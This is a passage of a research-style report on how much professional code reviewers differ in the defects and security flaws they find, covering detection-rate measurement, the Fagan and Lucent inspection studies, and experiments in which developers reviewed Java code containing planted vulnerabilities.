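# Differences between professional code reviewers in the defects they find

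## Code review and how a reviewer's detection rate is measured

In code review, people other than a program's author read its source code, without running it, to find faults before the program reaches its users. The results depend a good deal on the reviewer, and two engineers can find quite different defects in the same code. Measuring this difference requires comparing the number of defects each reviewer found with the total number in the code. That total is hard to establish because nobody knows for certain how many defects a piece of code contains.

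### From the inspection meeting to the online review

Formal code review dates from 1976, when Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* described a procedure then in use at IBM. Fagan considered four people a good team size: a moderator (preferably from an unrelated project), the program's designer, the programmer who wrote the code, and a tester. An inspection could open with an overview for the whole team, though Fagan's schedule omits this step for code. Each member then studies the documents alone, at roughly 125 lines of code an hour. When the team meets, one member, the "reader", paraphrases the material aloud, covering every piece of logic and every branch at least once, and the others interrupt when they suspect an error. The moderator records each error, its type and whether it is major or minor, then moves the team on, because the meeting is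 for finding errors, not solving them. The programmer then repairs the code and the moderator checks the repairs. If the repairs changed more than 5 percent of the material, the team inspects all of it again.

Fagan meant preparation mainly for understanding and expected most errors to surface in the meeting, so his procedure produces a score for the team but not for individual reviewers. By the 1990s researchers had moved more of the detection into preparation. In *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) describe three steps, preparation, collection and repair, with each reviewer looking for as many defects as possible during preparation. In *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading*, Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich (1999) treat detection as individual work and use the meeting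 only to merge the lists and remove mistaken entries. When reviewers search for defects on their own and write down what they find, an experimenter can score each of them.

Most review today is of a different kind, lightweight and tool-based. *Modern Code Review*, a case study of Google that draws on the logs of 9 million reviewed changes, describes this kind as the norm in both open-source and industrial projects. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (Davila and Nunes, 2021) describes a typical process, based on the literature. An author packages a code change with a description, a person or tool picks suitable reviewers, and the tool notifies them. Each reviewer then compares the new code with the old when it suits them, writes comments beside particular lines, and discusses them with the author. The reviewers accept the change, reject it or ask for rework,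 which starts another round. In Google's Chrome browser project, as described in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (Krutauz, Dey and colleagues, 2020), a reviewer approves a change by replying "lgtm", for "looks good to me".

The change from inspections to modern review has mostly made reviewers harder to measure, because a modern review records a decision and perhaps some comments rather than a list of errors. An approval that says only "lgtm" ("looks good to me") looks the same whether the reviewer spent an hour on sound code or ten seconds on code he did not read.

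Review comments are often about upkeep, such as clearer names, simpler structure or a missing explanation, rather than defects. For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, Bird and Bacchelli interviewed and surveyed developers and managers at Microsoft and sorted hundreds of review comments. Finding defects was the main motive for review, but the reviews had less to do with defects than people expected. In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius classified 388 findings from nine industrial reviews and 371 from 23 student reviews. Three quarters of the findings concerned how easy the code was to understand and modify, and had no effect on what the software visibly did. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects*, which covers over 1,400 changes that two projects made during review, reports a similar 75 to 25 ratio of maintainability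 changes to functional ones.

This work is useful because code that people can follow is easier to change later. Krutauz and colleagues also note that, according to recent studies, review is shifting towards discussion and sharing knowledge. But a reviewer can leave many useful comments on a change and still miss every fault in it.

### What counts as finding a defect

In this report, a defect is a flaw that makes the program behave wrongly. Fagan defined an error similarly, as any condition that causes a malfunction or prevents the program from producing the specified results. For example, a payment routine has a defect if it charges a customer twice when the connection drops, but not if it works and merely has a confusing name. The literature uses the term inconsistently. Mäntylä and Lassenius, for instance, also count maintainability problems as defects, and a detection rate that includes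 these cannot be compared with one that leaves them out.

Porter and colleagues classified each reported issue by what the code's author had done about it after the inspection. If resolving it took a change that affected how the program runs, they counted it as a true defect. If the author fixed it but the program ran as before, they counted it as a "soft maintenance" issue, and if nobody had to do anything, they counted it as a false positive. This method depends on the author's judgement, so they also interviewed the authors.

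A vulnerability is a defect that an attacker could exploit. For example, a web shop might show customers their own invoices but also show anyone's invoice to a visitor who changes the number in the page's address. A reviewer who checks only that the code does what its users want will miss this defect, because the shop works correctly for honest customers.

A false alarm is a reported defect that turns out not to be one. With these terms in place, two fractions describe a reviewer's work on a piece of code:

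$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{\text{known defects that the reviewer reported}}{\text{all known defects in the code}} \times 100$$

$$\text{share of reports correct} = \frac{\text{reports that name a real defect}}{\text{all defect reports the reviewer made}} \times 100$$

Neither formula counts comments about maintainability. Fagan published the upper formula in 1976 as "error detection efficiency", applying it to a whole inspection and dividing by the total errors in the product. The lower formula is the complement of a figure in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997), the percentage of an individual's suspected defects that the meeting rejected.

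A single number is not enough to measure a reviewer's performance. In a hypothetical experiment, two reviewers examine a module containing ten planted defects. Reviewer A submits four reports, all correct. Reviewer B submits thirty, seven of which are about planted defects.

| | Reports | Planted defects named | False alarms | Detection rate | Share of reports correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 4 | 4 | 0 | 40% | 100% |
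| Reviewer B | 30 | 7 | 23 | 70% | 23% |

B has a much higher detection rate, and A has a higher share of correct reports. Neither measure is enough alone, because a reviewer could do well on the first by flagging every line in the file and on the second by reporting only a single defect he was sure of. If the author needs ten minutes to look into each report, A's list takes 40 minutes and B's takes five hours, so each of B's three additional defects requires nearly an hour and a half of extra work. That is worthwhile if one of them would have let a stranger into other people's bank accounts, but probably not if the module draws icons in a menu. An author who has just dismissed a dozen false alarms may also give the next report less attention than it deserves.

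Both fractions are cruder than they look. They count every defect equally, whether it garbles a log message or corrupts a database. Someone also has to decide whether a vague report, such as "this loop looks risky", counts as identifying the defect in that loop, and a lenient rule raises everyone's rate. With only ten defects, one lucky find changes the rate by ten percentage points, which is tolerable for comparing groups of reviewers but too coarse for certifying an individual. A rate measured without a time limit is also a poor guide to what the same person would catch in twenty minutes.

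### Knowing what there was to find

Measuring a reviewer's detection rate requires a complete list of the defects in the code. Researchers can approximate this list in three ways, and their choice can greatly change the measured rate.

In some studies, the experimenters seed the code with defects. Laitenberger and colleagues used modules from running systems at the German firm Bosch Telecom, which they could assume were almost free of defects. They asked the developer who wrote each module, or another very experienced developer, to add some. The added defects had to resemble those that testing usually finds, and compilers and other automatic checkers had to be unable to catch them. The modules were 375 to 915 lines long, and the final list for each contained 8 to 16 defects. Seeding is the cleanest basis for comparing people because every reader of a module faces the same defects.

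Seeding can bias the detection rate in either direction because, as Laitenberger and colleagues concede, one person may plant defects that are easier or harder to find than another's. Still, reviewers probably find a larger share of the defects in seeded code than in everyday work. The Bosch modules held about 14 to 29 known defects per thousand lines, and participants in this kind of exercise know there are defects to find, whereas everyday reviewers can't be sure. Planted defects also tend to sit in one place, while some of the worst real ones arise between two modules that are each correct on their own. The rule against machine-detectable defects, however, lowers the rate by removing some defects that are easy to find.

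Real code may contain defects that nobody planted. If three of reviewer B's 23 "false alarms" were genuine faults that the experimenters had overlooked, B would get no credit for them when scored against the planted list alone. Laitenberger and colleagues added any such defect to the list and rechecked the other reviewers' reports. In this invented example, the list would grow to thirteen and B's detection rate would rise from 70 to 77 percent, while A's would fall from 40 to 31 percent because A reported none of the three added defects.

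When no defects have been planted, experimenters can give the same code to several reviewers, check their reports, and treat all the genuine defects found as the full list. This biases detection rates upwards, because the list omits defects that everyone missed. If code contains ten defects, and reviewer A finds four and reviewer B finds seven, with three in common, the pooled list has eight. A then scores 50 percent instead of 40, and B scores 88 percent instead of 70. The bias grows as the number of reviewers falls, and a lone reviewer who finds a single genuine defect scores 100 percent regardless of how many others the code contains.

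Statisticians have a partial remedy, capture-recapture, which comes from counting wild animals. B found three of the four defects that A found. If that is typical of B, then B's seven finds are about three quarters of everything in the code, and the total is

$$N \approx \frac{4 \times 7}{3} \approx 9.3$$

which is close to the true ten. The estimate holds only if the two work independently and, roughly, if no defect is easier to spot than another. Conspicuous defects that both reviewers catch swell the overlap, so that the estimated total comes out too low and the detection rates too high. Reviewers who look for different kinds of trouble shrink the overlap and produce the opposite error. Porter and colleagues tried the method on their inspections at Lucent Technologies, a maker of telephone equipment, and gave it up, partly because their inspectors often found completely separate sets of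 defects. With no overlap at all the formula divides by zero.

**Later failures.** The remaining method is to wait for defects to show up in use. For a program at the insurer Aetna, Fagan took the total to be the errors found in inspections, in testing and in the first six months of use. Porter and colleagues consider such tracking the most accurate of the approaches they weighed, but the figures arrive long after the project has ended. It too usually overstates the detection rate, because the total omits defects that have not yet caused trouble. The error could be very large for vulnerabilities. The flaw in the invoice page above never causes a failure in normal use, so it is counted only if somebody looks for it.

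The measurement can also err in the other direction, making a review look worse than it was. Porter and colleagues point out that it can be extremely hard to tell whether a late defect comes from the original work or from an enhancement that a customer requested afterwards, which the review should not be blamed for. Tying a failure to a person is harder still. Krutauz and colleagues assign a defect to a Chrome release if it was reported between that release and the next, and then link it to files and directories. This works for studying a whole project, but it does not identify which reviewer missed the defect.

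### Why a tally from ordinary work is not a detection rate

Companies with online review tools have plenty of records of the defects each reviewer has reported, but these counts don't measure detection rate, which also depends on how many defects the code contained. A reviewer who finds twelve of the forty defects in one module has a detection rate of 30 percent, and a colleague who finds three of the four in another has a rate of 75 percent, yet ranking them by defects reported puts the first reviewer far ahead. Porter and colleagues describe the same difficulty for whole inspections. The defects in the code are those observed plus those remaining, so a low number observed may mean a poor inspection or clean code. Dividing by the number of lines helps a little, but only if all code is about equally faulty to begin with.

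Fagan's own use of inspection counts depends on a similar assumption. He ranked modules by errors found per thousand lines so that managers could test the worst ones harder, and noted that the ranking holds if the detection efficiency of the inspections was fairly constant. In his example, if an inspection catches half the errors and has found ten, about ten remain. This estimate requires knowing the detection rate. If reviewers differ widely, a module can rank worst because it had an unusually good reviewer.

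A reviewer's defect count is even harder to interpret in modern code review. Reviewers rarely receive changes at random, and a team may well send its riskiest code to its most trusted reviewer, who then has more defects to find. Most review comments concern maintainability. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* reports that developers discarded between 7 and 35 percent of review comments, but that range doesn't measure false alarms, because an author in a hurry can discard a correct comment. Between 10 and 22 percent of the changes made during review had no explicit comment behind them, so some improvements are not credited to any reviewer.

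People also change their behavior when their work is counted. Fagan insisted that managers must never use inspection results to appraise the programmers whose code was inspected, and warned against killing "the goose that lays the golden eggs". The same caution seems right for reviewers, who could raise their count just by writing more comments. Researchers who want to measure an individual's detection rate have therefore generally had to stage the review, giving several reviewers the same code and keeping a list of its defects.

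## How far inspectors differed in experiments with professionals

Since the 1970s, experimenters have given groups of professionals the same program or document and counted the defects they found. The professionals differed a good deal, but it is hard to say by how much, because most of these experiments compared methods, such as reading code and testing it, and mainly report an average for each method. An average detection rate of 50 percent among ten reviewers could mean that each found half of the defects, or that five found all of them and five found none.

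Differences between people complicate comparisons of methods. A method may look good only because an unusually able person happened to use it. Lott and Rombach (1996), in *Repeatable Software Engineering Experiments for Comparing Defect-Detection Techniques*, call this a selection effect and count it among the most important threats to such experiments. Measuring the same people on several tasks lets the experimenter partly separate the person's effect from the method's.

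Standard deviation, roughly the typical distance between one reviewer's score and the average, is the best measure of the spread. The ratio of the best score to the worst is less useful because it depends on only two reviewers, tends to grow as more people take part, and becomes infinite if anyone finds nothing.

### Experiments that compared methods

In *A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections* (1978), Myers had 59 highly experienced data processing professionals look for errors in a small program written in PL/I, an IBM programming language. Myers reports "a tremendous amount of variability among subjects". The participants used seven methods between them, and how well they detected certain types of error depended on the method. Walkthroughs and inspections, in which people go through the code without running it, found errors about as well as the methods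 that used a computer. Taking cost into account, the best results came from pairs who tested the program separately and then pooled their findings.

The program was a text formatter. Basili and Selby (1985) reused it in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, but dropped some of the more controversial errors listed in Myers's article, which left nine. Myers's participants therefore presumably had somewhat more than nine to find. With so few errors, some of the "tremendous" variability was probably luck.

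Basili and Selby added three programs: a plotting routine with six defects, a set of list-handling utilities with seven, and a program for maintaining a bibliographic database with twelve. Some of the 34 defects were the original programmers' mistakes and others were seeded. The professionals were 32 mathematicians, physicists and engineers who developed ground support software for satellites at NASA and a contractor, Computer Sciences Corporation. Their experience averaged 10 years, with a standard deviation of 5.7 years, and ranged from a year and a half to more than twenty years.

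Each of them examined three programs, and the experiment compared three techniques:

- In functional testing, the tester builds test cases from the program's specification, runs them, and checks the results against the specification.
- In structural testing, the tester studies the source code and devises tests until every statement has run at least once.
- In code reading, the reader never runs the program. He works out what each small part does, combines these into an account of what the whole program does, and compares that account with the specification.

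The professionals found more defects by reading than by either kind of testing, and found them faster. This is a strong result for reading because the programs had no comments, which Basili and Selby describe as a worst case for readers, and because the professionals had mostly used functional testing before. *A comparison of software verification techniques*, a report from NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory, also ranks code reading first and structural testing last. It probably describes the same experiment, since the setting and techniques are the same, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

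A person's score in such an experiment depends partly on the program and the technique. The number of defects people found varied with the type of program, so a reviewer who happened to get an easy program would look better than an equally able colleague who got a hard one. Converting scores to percentages does not correct for this, and it also makes one extra find add 17 percentage points in the plotting routine but only 8 in the database program. Code readers found more of the defects in the interfaces between parts of a program, while functional testers found more of those in its control flow.

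Basili and Selby also asked participants to estimate what share of the defects they had found. Code readers gave the most accurate estimates and functional testers the least accurate. This is somewhat reassuring for code review, since reviewers who know they have probably missed a lot can ask for a second opinion.

In *Testing the value of checklists in code inspections* (2008), Hatton had all 308 inspections cover the same code, so differences between programs could not affect the results. He tested whether a checklist, which directs reviewers to known areas of past failure, helps them find defects. He found no statistically significant benefit.

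With so many inspections, a null result puts a rough limit on how much checklists could have mattered compared with everything else that separates one inspection from another. Suppose that half the inspections used a checklist, that all were independent, and that the scores within each half had a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The standard error of the difference between the two averages would be

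$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{154}+\frac{1}{154}} \approx 0.11\,\sigma$$

An experiment of this size has about an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of $0.32\,\sigma$. If the standard deviation between inspections were 15 percentage points, it would probably have detected a five-point improvement from a checklist. Under these assumptions, the checklist's effect was probably less than a third of the standard deviation between inspections.

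### Requirements documents: the Lucent replication

A requirements document describes what a program should do before anyone writes it. Its defects are missing, ambiguous, contradictory or wrong statements, and a reader has no code to trace to find them. Detection rates for these documents are therefore weak evidence about detection rates for code, though the experiments on requirements documents are often better documented than those on code.

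Porter and Votta, in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, ran an experiment with 48 graduate students in computer science, then repeated it with 18 professional developers at Lucent, who took part during a training course. Participants worked in teams of three, so there were six professional teams. Each team inspected two documents, a 24-page specification for a system that monitors the water level in a steam generator and a 31-page one for a car's cruise control. The first had 42 known defects and the second had 26, all of which had arisen naturally. Each participant had up to two hours to search alone before the team met to merge its findings.

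The experiment compared three ways of searching. Some reviewers received only a classification of defect types, and others also received a checklist of detailed questions. In the third group each member of a team followed a different "scenario", a step-by-step procedure for finding one class of defect, such as inconsistent data types. Porter and Votta measured individuals as well as teams, but the detection rates they tabulate are for teams only:

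| Method | Professional teams, water level | Professional teams, cruise control | Student average, water level | Student average, cruise control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further guidance | 19%, 29% | 27%, 27% | 43% | 31% |
| Checklist | 17%, 17% | 12%, 19% | 41% | 24% |
| Scenarios | 31%, 55% | 27%, 38% | 57% | 45% |

The twelve professional results range from 12 to 55 percent, with an average of 27 percent and a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. Choice of method accounts for about two thirds of the variance. Among teams using the same method, the standard deviation falls to about 8 points, which is roughly what chance alone would produce with so few defects to find. Porter and Votta tested for differences between the professional teams and found none that were statistically significant, but six teams are too few to rule out quite large differences.

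The 18 individuals may still have differed in skill. Each team's result pools the work of three people, so a strong reader can make up for a weak one, and the team figures can't show how often that happened. Carver's 2003 dissertation, *The Impact of Background and Experience on Software Inspections*, draws on many inspection studies and reports that individual performance varies widely even among inspectors using the same technique.

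The students did better than the professionals in every row of the table. Their 32 team inspections averaged 41 percent, against the professionals' 27. The students were taking a graduate course in formal methods, and most of each specification was in a formal tabular notation that was not standard in industry, so the result does not show that students are better inspectors. More than half of the students also had at least two years of industrial experience. Working conditions differed slightly, since the students worked in fixed two-hour sessions while the professionals chose their own times.

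Porter and Votta make a narrower claim, that students can stand in for professionals in experiments comparing methods, because almost all the statistical tests gave the same result in both groups. That is reasonable for their experiment, but it did not hold as well for Basili and Selby. Before they turned to professionals, they compared the methods on two groups of students, 42 in all, who averaged less than two years of experience. In one group, code reading and functional testing did equally well and both beat structural testing. In the other, the three methods did not differ. Reading was clearly ahead only among the professionals. Even when students rank the methods correctly, their detection rates and the spread between them are a poor guide to those of professionals. In Porter and Votta's experiment, there was a gap of 14 points between the students and the professionals.

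### Eighteen months of inspections at Lucent

The most informative experiment on differences between professional code reviewers took place on a live project at Lucent. From June 1994 to December 1995, Porter and colleagues followed a team writing a compiler of more than 55,000 new lines of C++ for the programmers of Lucent's 5ESS telephone switch. They collected data on 88 code inspections, which produced 233 individual preparation reports, in which reviewers listed suspected defects on their own before meeting.

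Of the eleven regular reviewers, six were writing the compiler and five worked on other projects. All had been with the organisation for at least five years and had been trained in inspection, but most of their earlier work was in C and few were highly experienced with C++. Another six developers helped with one or two inspections each at busy times. Each regular reviewer produced about 20 reports on average, far more than the two or three tasks per person in a typical laboratory experiment.

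The researchers randomly chose the form of inspection and the reviewers for each unit of code. A team had one, two or four reviewers besides the code's author. Either one team inspected the unit or two teams inspected it separately. In some of the two-team inspections, the author had to fix the defects the first team found before the second team started. Reviewers had no checklist or special role, and they could prepare for as long as they liked.

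One of the researchers joined the development team and attended 125 of the 130 meetings. He made sure that reviewers did not add problems to their own lists that first came up in the meeting. Without this check, reviewers who had found few problems themselves could have scored well by writing down what they heard there.

Porter and colleagues ran the experiment to find the best way to organise an inspection. Neither the size of the team nor the number of teams made a significant difference to the number of defects found. The researchers dropped inspections by a single reviewer after seven trials because these had found the fewest defects, but the effect of team size was not significant once they had allowed for differences in the code and the people. Repairing defects between the two inspections did not help either, and it made the process much slower. Inspections organised in the same way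 still found very different numbers of defects, so the researchers reanalysed the data to find out why.

#### How the eleven reviewers differed

The researchers counted the true defects, maintenance issues and false positives that each of the eleven reviewers, labelled A to K, raised during preparation. For each reviewer, they also counted the issues rejected at the meeting before reaching the author's repair list.

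Six of the reviewers found few true defects, for reasons that the count alone does not show. H and I raised few issues of any kind. J and K raised plenty, but the meeting rejected most of them. E and G also raised many, but most concerned maintenance, such as missing comments or departures from the coding standard. H and I may have needed to look harder or speak up more, while J and K needed better judgement about what counts as a defect. E and G may have been doing useful work that a count of true defects leaves out.

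Whether reviewers had developed the code themselves also seems to have mattered. The compiler's six developers, A to F, raised more issues on average than the five outsiders, and a very high share of the developers' issues concerned maintenance. F was the exception, with almost as many true defects as maintenance issues. Porter and colleagues suggest that the developers cared more about long-term maintenance because it was their own project. If so, part of the difference between reviewers came from what they wanted from the review rather than from how well they could read code.

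Reviewers who prepared longer tended to find more defects, but the correlation was only 0.26, so preparation time accounts for about 7 percent of the variance in defects found. Even this weak correlation may not mean that longer preparation helps. Finding a defect and writing it up takes time, so reviewers may have spent longer because the code contained more defects.

#### The model of what drove the results

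To weigh these influences against each other, Porter and colleagues built a statistical model that predicts the number of defects found in an inspection. They started with all the features of the inspection and the code, plus a yes-or-no variable for each of the eleven reviewers, and then discarded the variables that added little. Four remained: the size of the code unit, its function within the compiler (such as parsing or generating code), and the presence of reviewers B and F. In the usual form of such a model for counts, the prediction is

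$$\log(\text{expected defects}) = a_{\text{function}} + b\,\log(\text{size}) + c_B B + c_F F$$

where $B$ is 1 if reviewer B took part and 0 otherwise, and likewise for $F$. Having a particular reviewer on the team therefore multiplies the expected number of defects by a fixed factor.

This model explains about half of the variance between inspections. The contribution of each factor, measured after allowing for the others, was as follows:

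| Factor | Sum of squares | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the code | 59.6 | below 0.0001 |
| Function of the code | 43.8 | 0.03 |
| Reviewer F | 34.7 | 0.0005 |
| Reviewer B | 32.6 | 0.0007 |
| Repair between inspections | 4.0 | 0.22 |
| Team size | 2.7 | 0.61 |
| One or two inspections | 1.1 | 0.51 |
| Unexplained | 192.1 | |

The presence of either reviewer, B or F, accounted for more than four times as much variation as the three organisational factors combined. Together, the two reviewers accounted for 18 percent of the total, a figure that is approximate because the factors overlap. This suggests that a manager's choice of reviewers matters more than the number of meetings. Porter and colleagues recommend selecting the right reviewers or studying how the best ones work.

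The evidence that reviewers B and F stood out is fairly good, but the data do not support a full ranking. The model selected these two from eleven candidates, and the strongest of eleven will look impressive even when the true differences are small. Selection probably doesn't fully explain the result, since both p-values stay below 0.01 after a crude correction that multiplies them by eleven. B and F also remained in separate models of the defects found in preparation and in meetings. Results for the other reviewers varied more between models. An earlier, less strict version of the main model also kept C, G, H and I, the preparation model added E and J, and the meeting model added H, J and K.

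A more awkward problem is that six of the reviewers had also written the code. One author wrote 35 of the 88 units, and his units had the fewest reported defects. Nobody reviewed his own work, so this author reviewed only other people's code, which was likely to contain more defects. If he was B or F, he would look like a strong reviewer even if he was average. The model includes the code's function, which removes part of this bias because he wrote almost all the units for one function, the symbol table. Porter and colleagues left the author out of the model because authorship, function and the stage of the project were too closely linked to separate.

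The researchers also used their judgement in choosing the model. They replaced the stage of the project, which the automatic procedure had selected, with the function of the code because function was easier to interpret. This is defensible and they disclose it, but someone else could have arrived at a somewhat different model from the same data.

#### Defects found, but out of how many?

The main limit of the Lucent experiment is that it yields counts of defects found, not detection rates, because nobody knew how many defects the code contained. For example, inspections in the first three months found significantly more true defects than later ones, although the number of issues that reviewers raised did not fall. Porter and colleagues suggest either that the reviewers were getting worse or that the code's authors had learned to avoid real defects but not the other kinds of issue, and the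 counts are consistent with both explanations.

Detection rates can still be compared between people who reviewed the same unit, because they faced the same defects. If one reviewer found six defects and another found two, the first had three times the detection rate of the second, whether the unit contained eight defects or eighty. Reviewers at Lucent did find different numbers of defects in the same unit, so their detection rates differed. But the data can't show whether the better reviewer in a case like this caught 75 percent of the defects or 7.5 percent, which matters more when deciding whether a single review is enough.

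Differences between individuals also seem to have shrunk when people worked in pairs. When two pairs inspected the same unit separately, they usually found nearly the same number of defects. Porter and colleagues suggest that choosing reviewers at random tended to produce teams of similar ability. The pairs may still have found different defects, since individual inspectors on this project often found completely separate sets.

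The experiment covered one project, in one language, at one company, and Porter and colleagues say it would need to be repeated by others before anyone could generalise from it. They also conclude that the way to improve inspections is through better techniques for finding defects rather than better organisation. They found that varying the organisation made little difference, but they never varied the technique, so their data support the conclusion about organisation more than the one about technique. The evidence for technique at Lucent comes from Porter and Votta's separate experiment, which used requirements documents rather than code and found that scenarios raised the professional teams' average from 21 to 38 percent.

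The table below gives the experiments' evidence on how much results varied. The entries in its last column are not directly comparable, because some describe individuals, some teams and some whole inspections.

| Study | Participants | Material | Known defects | Evidence on spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myers | 59 professionals | Small PL/I program | Probably more than 9 | "Tremendous" variability between individuals |
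| Basili and Selby | 32 professionals; 42 students separately | Four small programs, three per person | 9, 6, 7 and 12 | Results varied with technique and program; professionals found most by reading |
| Porter and Votta | 18 professionals in 6 teams; 48 students in 16 teams | Two requirements documents | 42 and 26 | Professional teams: mean 27%, standard deviation 12 points, or about 8 within a method; student teams: mean 41%, standard deviation 13 points |
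| Porter and colleagues | 11 regular reviewers, all professionals | 88 inspections of new C++ code | Unknown | Two reviewers accounted for roughly 18% of the variance in defects found per inspection |
| Hatton | 308 inspections | One piece of code | Same for every inspection | No significant effect of checklists, so any effect was probably small beside the spread between inspections |

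## How many developers find security flaws in review

The inspection experiments mostly studied ordinary defects. Experiments on vulnerabilities, which often cause no trouble in normal use, usually plant one or two flaws in a short piece of code and count the reviewers who notice each one. This measures the share of reviewers who find a particular flaw but gives little information about any one person's detection rate. With one flaw to find, each reviewer scores either 0 or 100 percent. If a fifth of them find it, one developer in five may reliably spot flaws of that kind, or every developer may have a one-in-five chance each time. Distinguishing between these explanations requires testing the same people repeatedly.

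### Thirty hired reviewers

One experiment gave each reviewer several vulnerabilities to look for. *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection of Software Vulnerabilities*, a dissertation from the University of California, Berkeley, describes how researchers hired 30 people to carry out security reviews of a content management system, a program for editing and publishing a website. It had seven known vulnerabilities of three types:

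- In SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of a database command into a form, and the program runs it as if its own programmers had written it.
- In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets the site to display text that contains a script, which then runs in the browsers of other visitors.
- In cross-site request forgery, a hostile page makes the browser of someone who is logged in to the site send it a command, such as one to change a password.

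None of the 30 reviewers found all seven vulnerabilities, although they knew to look for them. The dissertation describes the reviewers' overall effectiveness as low and the variation between them as significant. Neither experience nor education correlated with effectiveness. But with only 30 people, a correlation must reach about 0.36 to be statistically significant, and the experiment had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3. Experience probably isn't the main factor, but it could still help somewhat.

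Reviewers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. This suggests that some of the variation came from how sure reviewers wanted to be before reporting a vulnerability. If they had differed only in knowledge, the opposite would be more likely, since someone who understands SQL injection well should find more real cases and raise fewer false alarms.

### A textbook flaw and an obscure one

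Braz, Fregnan and colleagues tested how much detection depends on the flaw itself in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021). Their 146 participants each reviewed a change of about 140 lines to a Java program that manages employees' holidays. Participants were randomly assigned one of two versions of the change.

One version had an SQL injection flaw. To look up an employee by ID, the program pasted the user's input directly into a database query. If a user entered a condition that is always true, such as "1 equals 1", instead of an ID, the query would match every employee in the table.

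The other version did not check for negative numbers when employees bought extra days of holiday. The program multiplied the number of days by a price, so if an employee bought minus five days, it would credit him with money instead of charging him.

Both flaws come from trusting user input, and a reviewer could see either one without looking beyond the change. The main difference is that SQL injection is well known and appears in textbooks with a standard example of the attack, whereas reviewers have to work out for themselves what a negative number of days would do.

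Braz and colleagues did not mention security at first. After the review they told participants that the change contained a vulnerability, without naming its type, and invited anyone who had missed it to look again.

| | SQL injection (80 reviewers) | Unchecked quantity (66 reviewers) |
|---|---|---|
| Found in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found after the warning | 13 (16%) | 7 (11%) |
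| Never found | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

These percentages come from the counts in the paper's tables. For the unchecked quantity, the paper's text gives 18 percent in the first review and 40 percent after the warning, but the tables give 21 and 32 percent. Sampling error matters more than these discrepancies. With groups of this size, the 95 percent confidence intervals are about 54 to 75 percent for SQL injection and 13 to 33 percent for the unchecked quantity.

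Even so, the difference in how often developers found each flaw is far too large to be chance, and random assignment makes it unlikely that one group was more skilled. The share of developers who can find vulnerabilities therefore depends on which vulnerabilities they are looking for. An employer who tested candidates only on SQL injection would greatly overestimate how well they would do on the flaw in the holiday price.

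The warning helped with both flaws, but much more with the well-known SQL injection than with the unchecked quantity. After the warning, 13 of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection found it (46 percent), compared with 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked quantity (13 percent). Many of those who found the SQL injection on the second attempt said they had needed a reminder to think about security. A few had noticed it the first time but had not been sure enough to report it.

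Braz and colleagues had also planted an ordinary bug in the change to check that participants were taking the task seriously, and about half of them found it. Eight of the explanations for missing the unchecked quantity were that the participant had mistaken this bug for the vulnerability.

This part of the experiment had no comparison group that looked again without a warning. The count could only go up, because people who had already found the flaw were still counted, and a second look might have helped a little by itself. The ordinary bug is some evidence against that explanation, since none of the seventy people who missed it in the first review reported it in the second. But by then they were looking for something else, if they looked again at all.

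### Telling reviewers to look for security problems

Giving the reminder to only some reviewers before they start is a better test of it. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) did this with 150 participants, who reviewed 160 lines of Java for registering users on a website. The code had two vulnerabilities that both expose sensitive data.

The first flaw was in the error handling. When a database query failed, the program copied the query into its error log, including the user's email address and unencrypted password. Anyone with access to the log could then sign in as that user.

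The second flaw was in how the program protected stored passwords. A secure program stores only a hash of each password, a scrambled version that is hard to turn back into the original. This program used MD5, an old hashing method that security specialists have regarded as broken for years. Computers can run MD5 very quickly, so an attacker who steals the hashes can test enormous numbers of guesses against them. Two security engineers tried the task before the experiment, and each found both flaws.

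The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. The first received no special instructions. The second was told that the researchers were interested in security issues and read a definition of a vulnerability. The other two received the same instructions as the second, plus a checklist they had to work through. One checklist had 22 questions adapted from a well-known security guide, some of them irrelevant to the code, as they would be in practice. The other had seven questions, all relevant.

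| Group | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Told to look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Told, with 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Told, with 7-item checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

(The paper prints 61 percent in the last cell, but 28 of 41 is 68 percent.)

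A sentence or two about security raised the share of developers who found each flaw by about 40 percentage points, so the low figures in the top row can't be due mainly to ignorance. Many of the developers in that group could presumably have found the flaws but were checking something else. The most common reason they gave for missing the password in the log was that they had concentrated on other aspects of the code.

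Telling reviewers to look for security problems helped less when they lacked the relevant knowledge. Among the instructed reviewers who still missed the MD5 flaw, the usual explanation was that they hadn't known enough about it. Across the three instructed groups, 33 of 117 people (28 percent) found neither flaw.

#### Why developers need telling

*Software Security during Modern Code Review* (Braz and Bacchelli, 2022) helps explain why the instruction worked so well. Braz and Bacchelli first asked 182 practitioners, most of them developers with at least three years of experience, what kinds of issue they looked for in reviews. Only 9 mentioned security, but when the questions turned to security, 111 said they always considered it.

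Some of the 111 may consider security without mentioning it, but the experiment makes it more plausible that they don't. If most developers always considered security, telling them to do so would not have made such a difference. The habit may be weak partly because developers get little recognition for it. Although 126 survey respondents worked for companies or projects that expected developers to ensure security, 122 received no acknowledgement for reviewing code with security in mind.

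#### Why the checklists added so little

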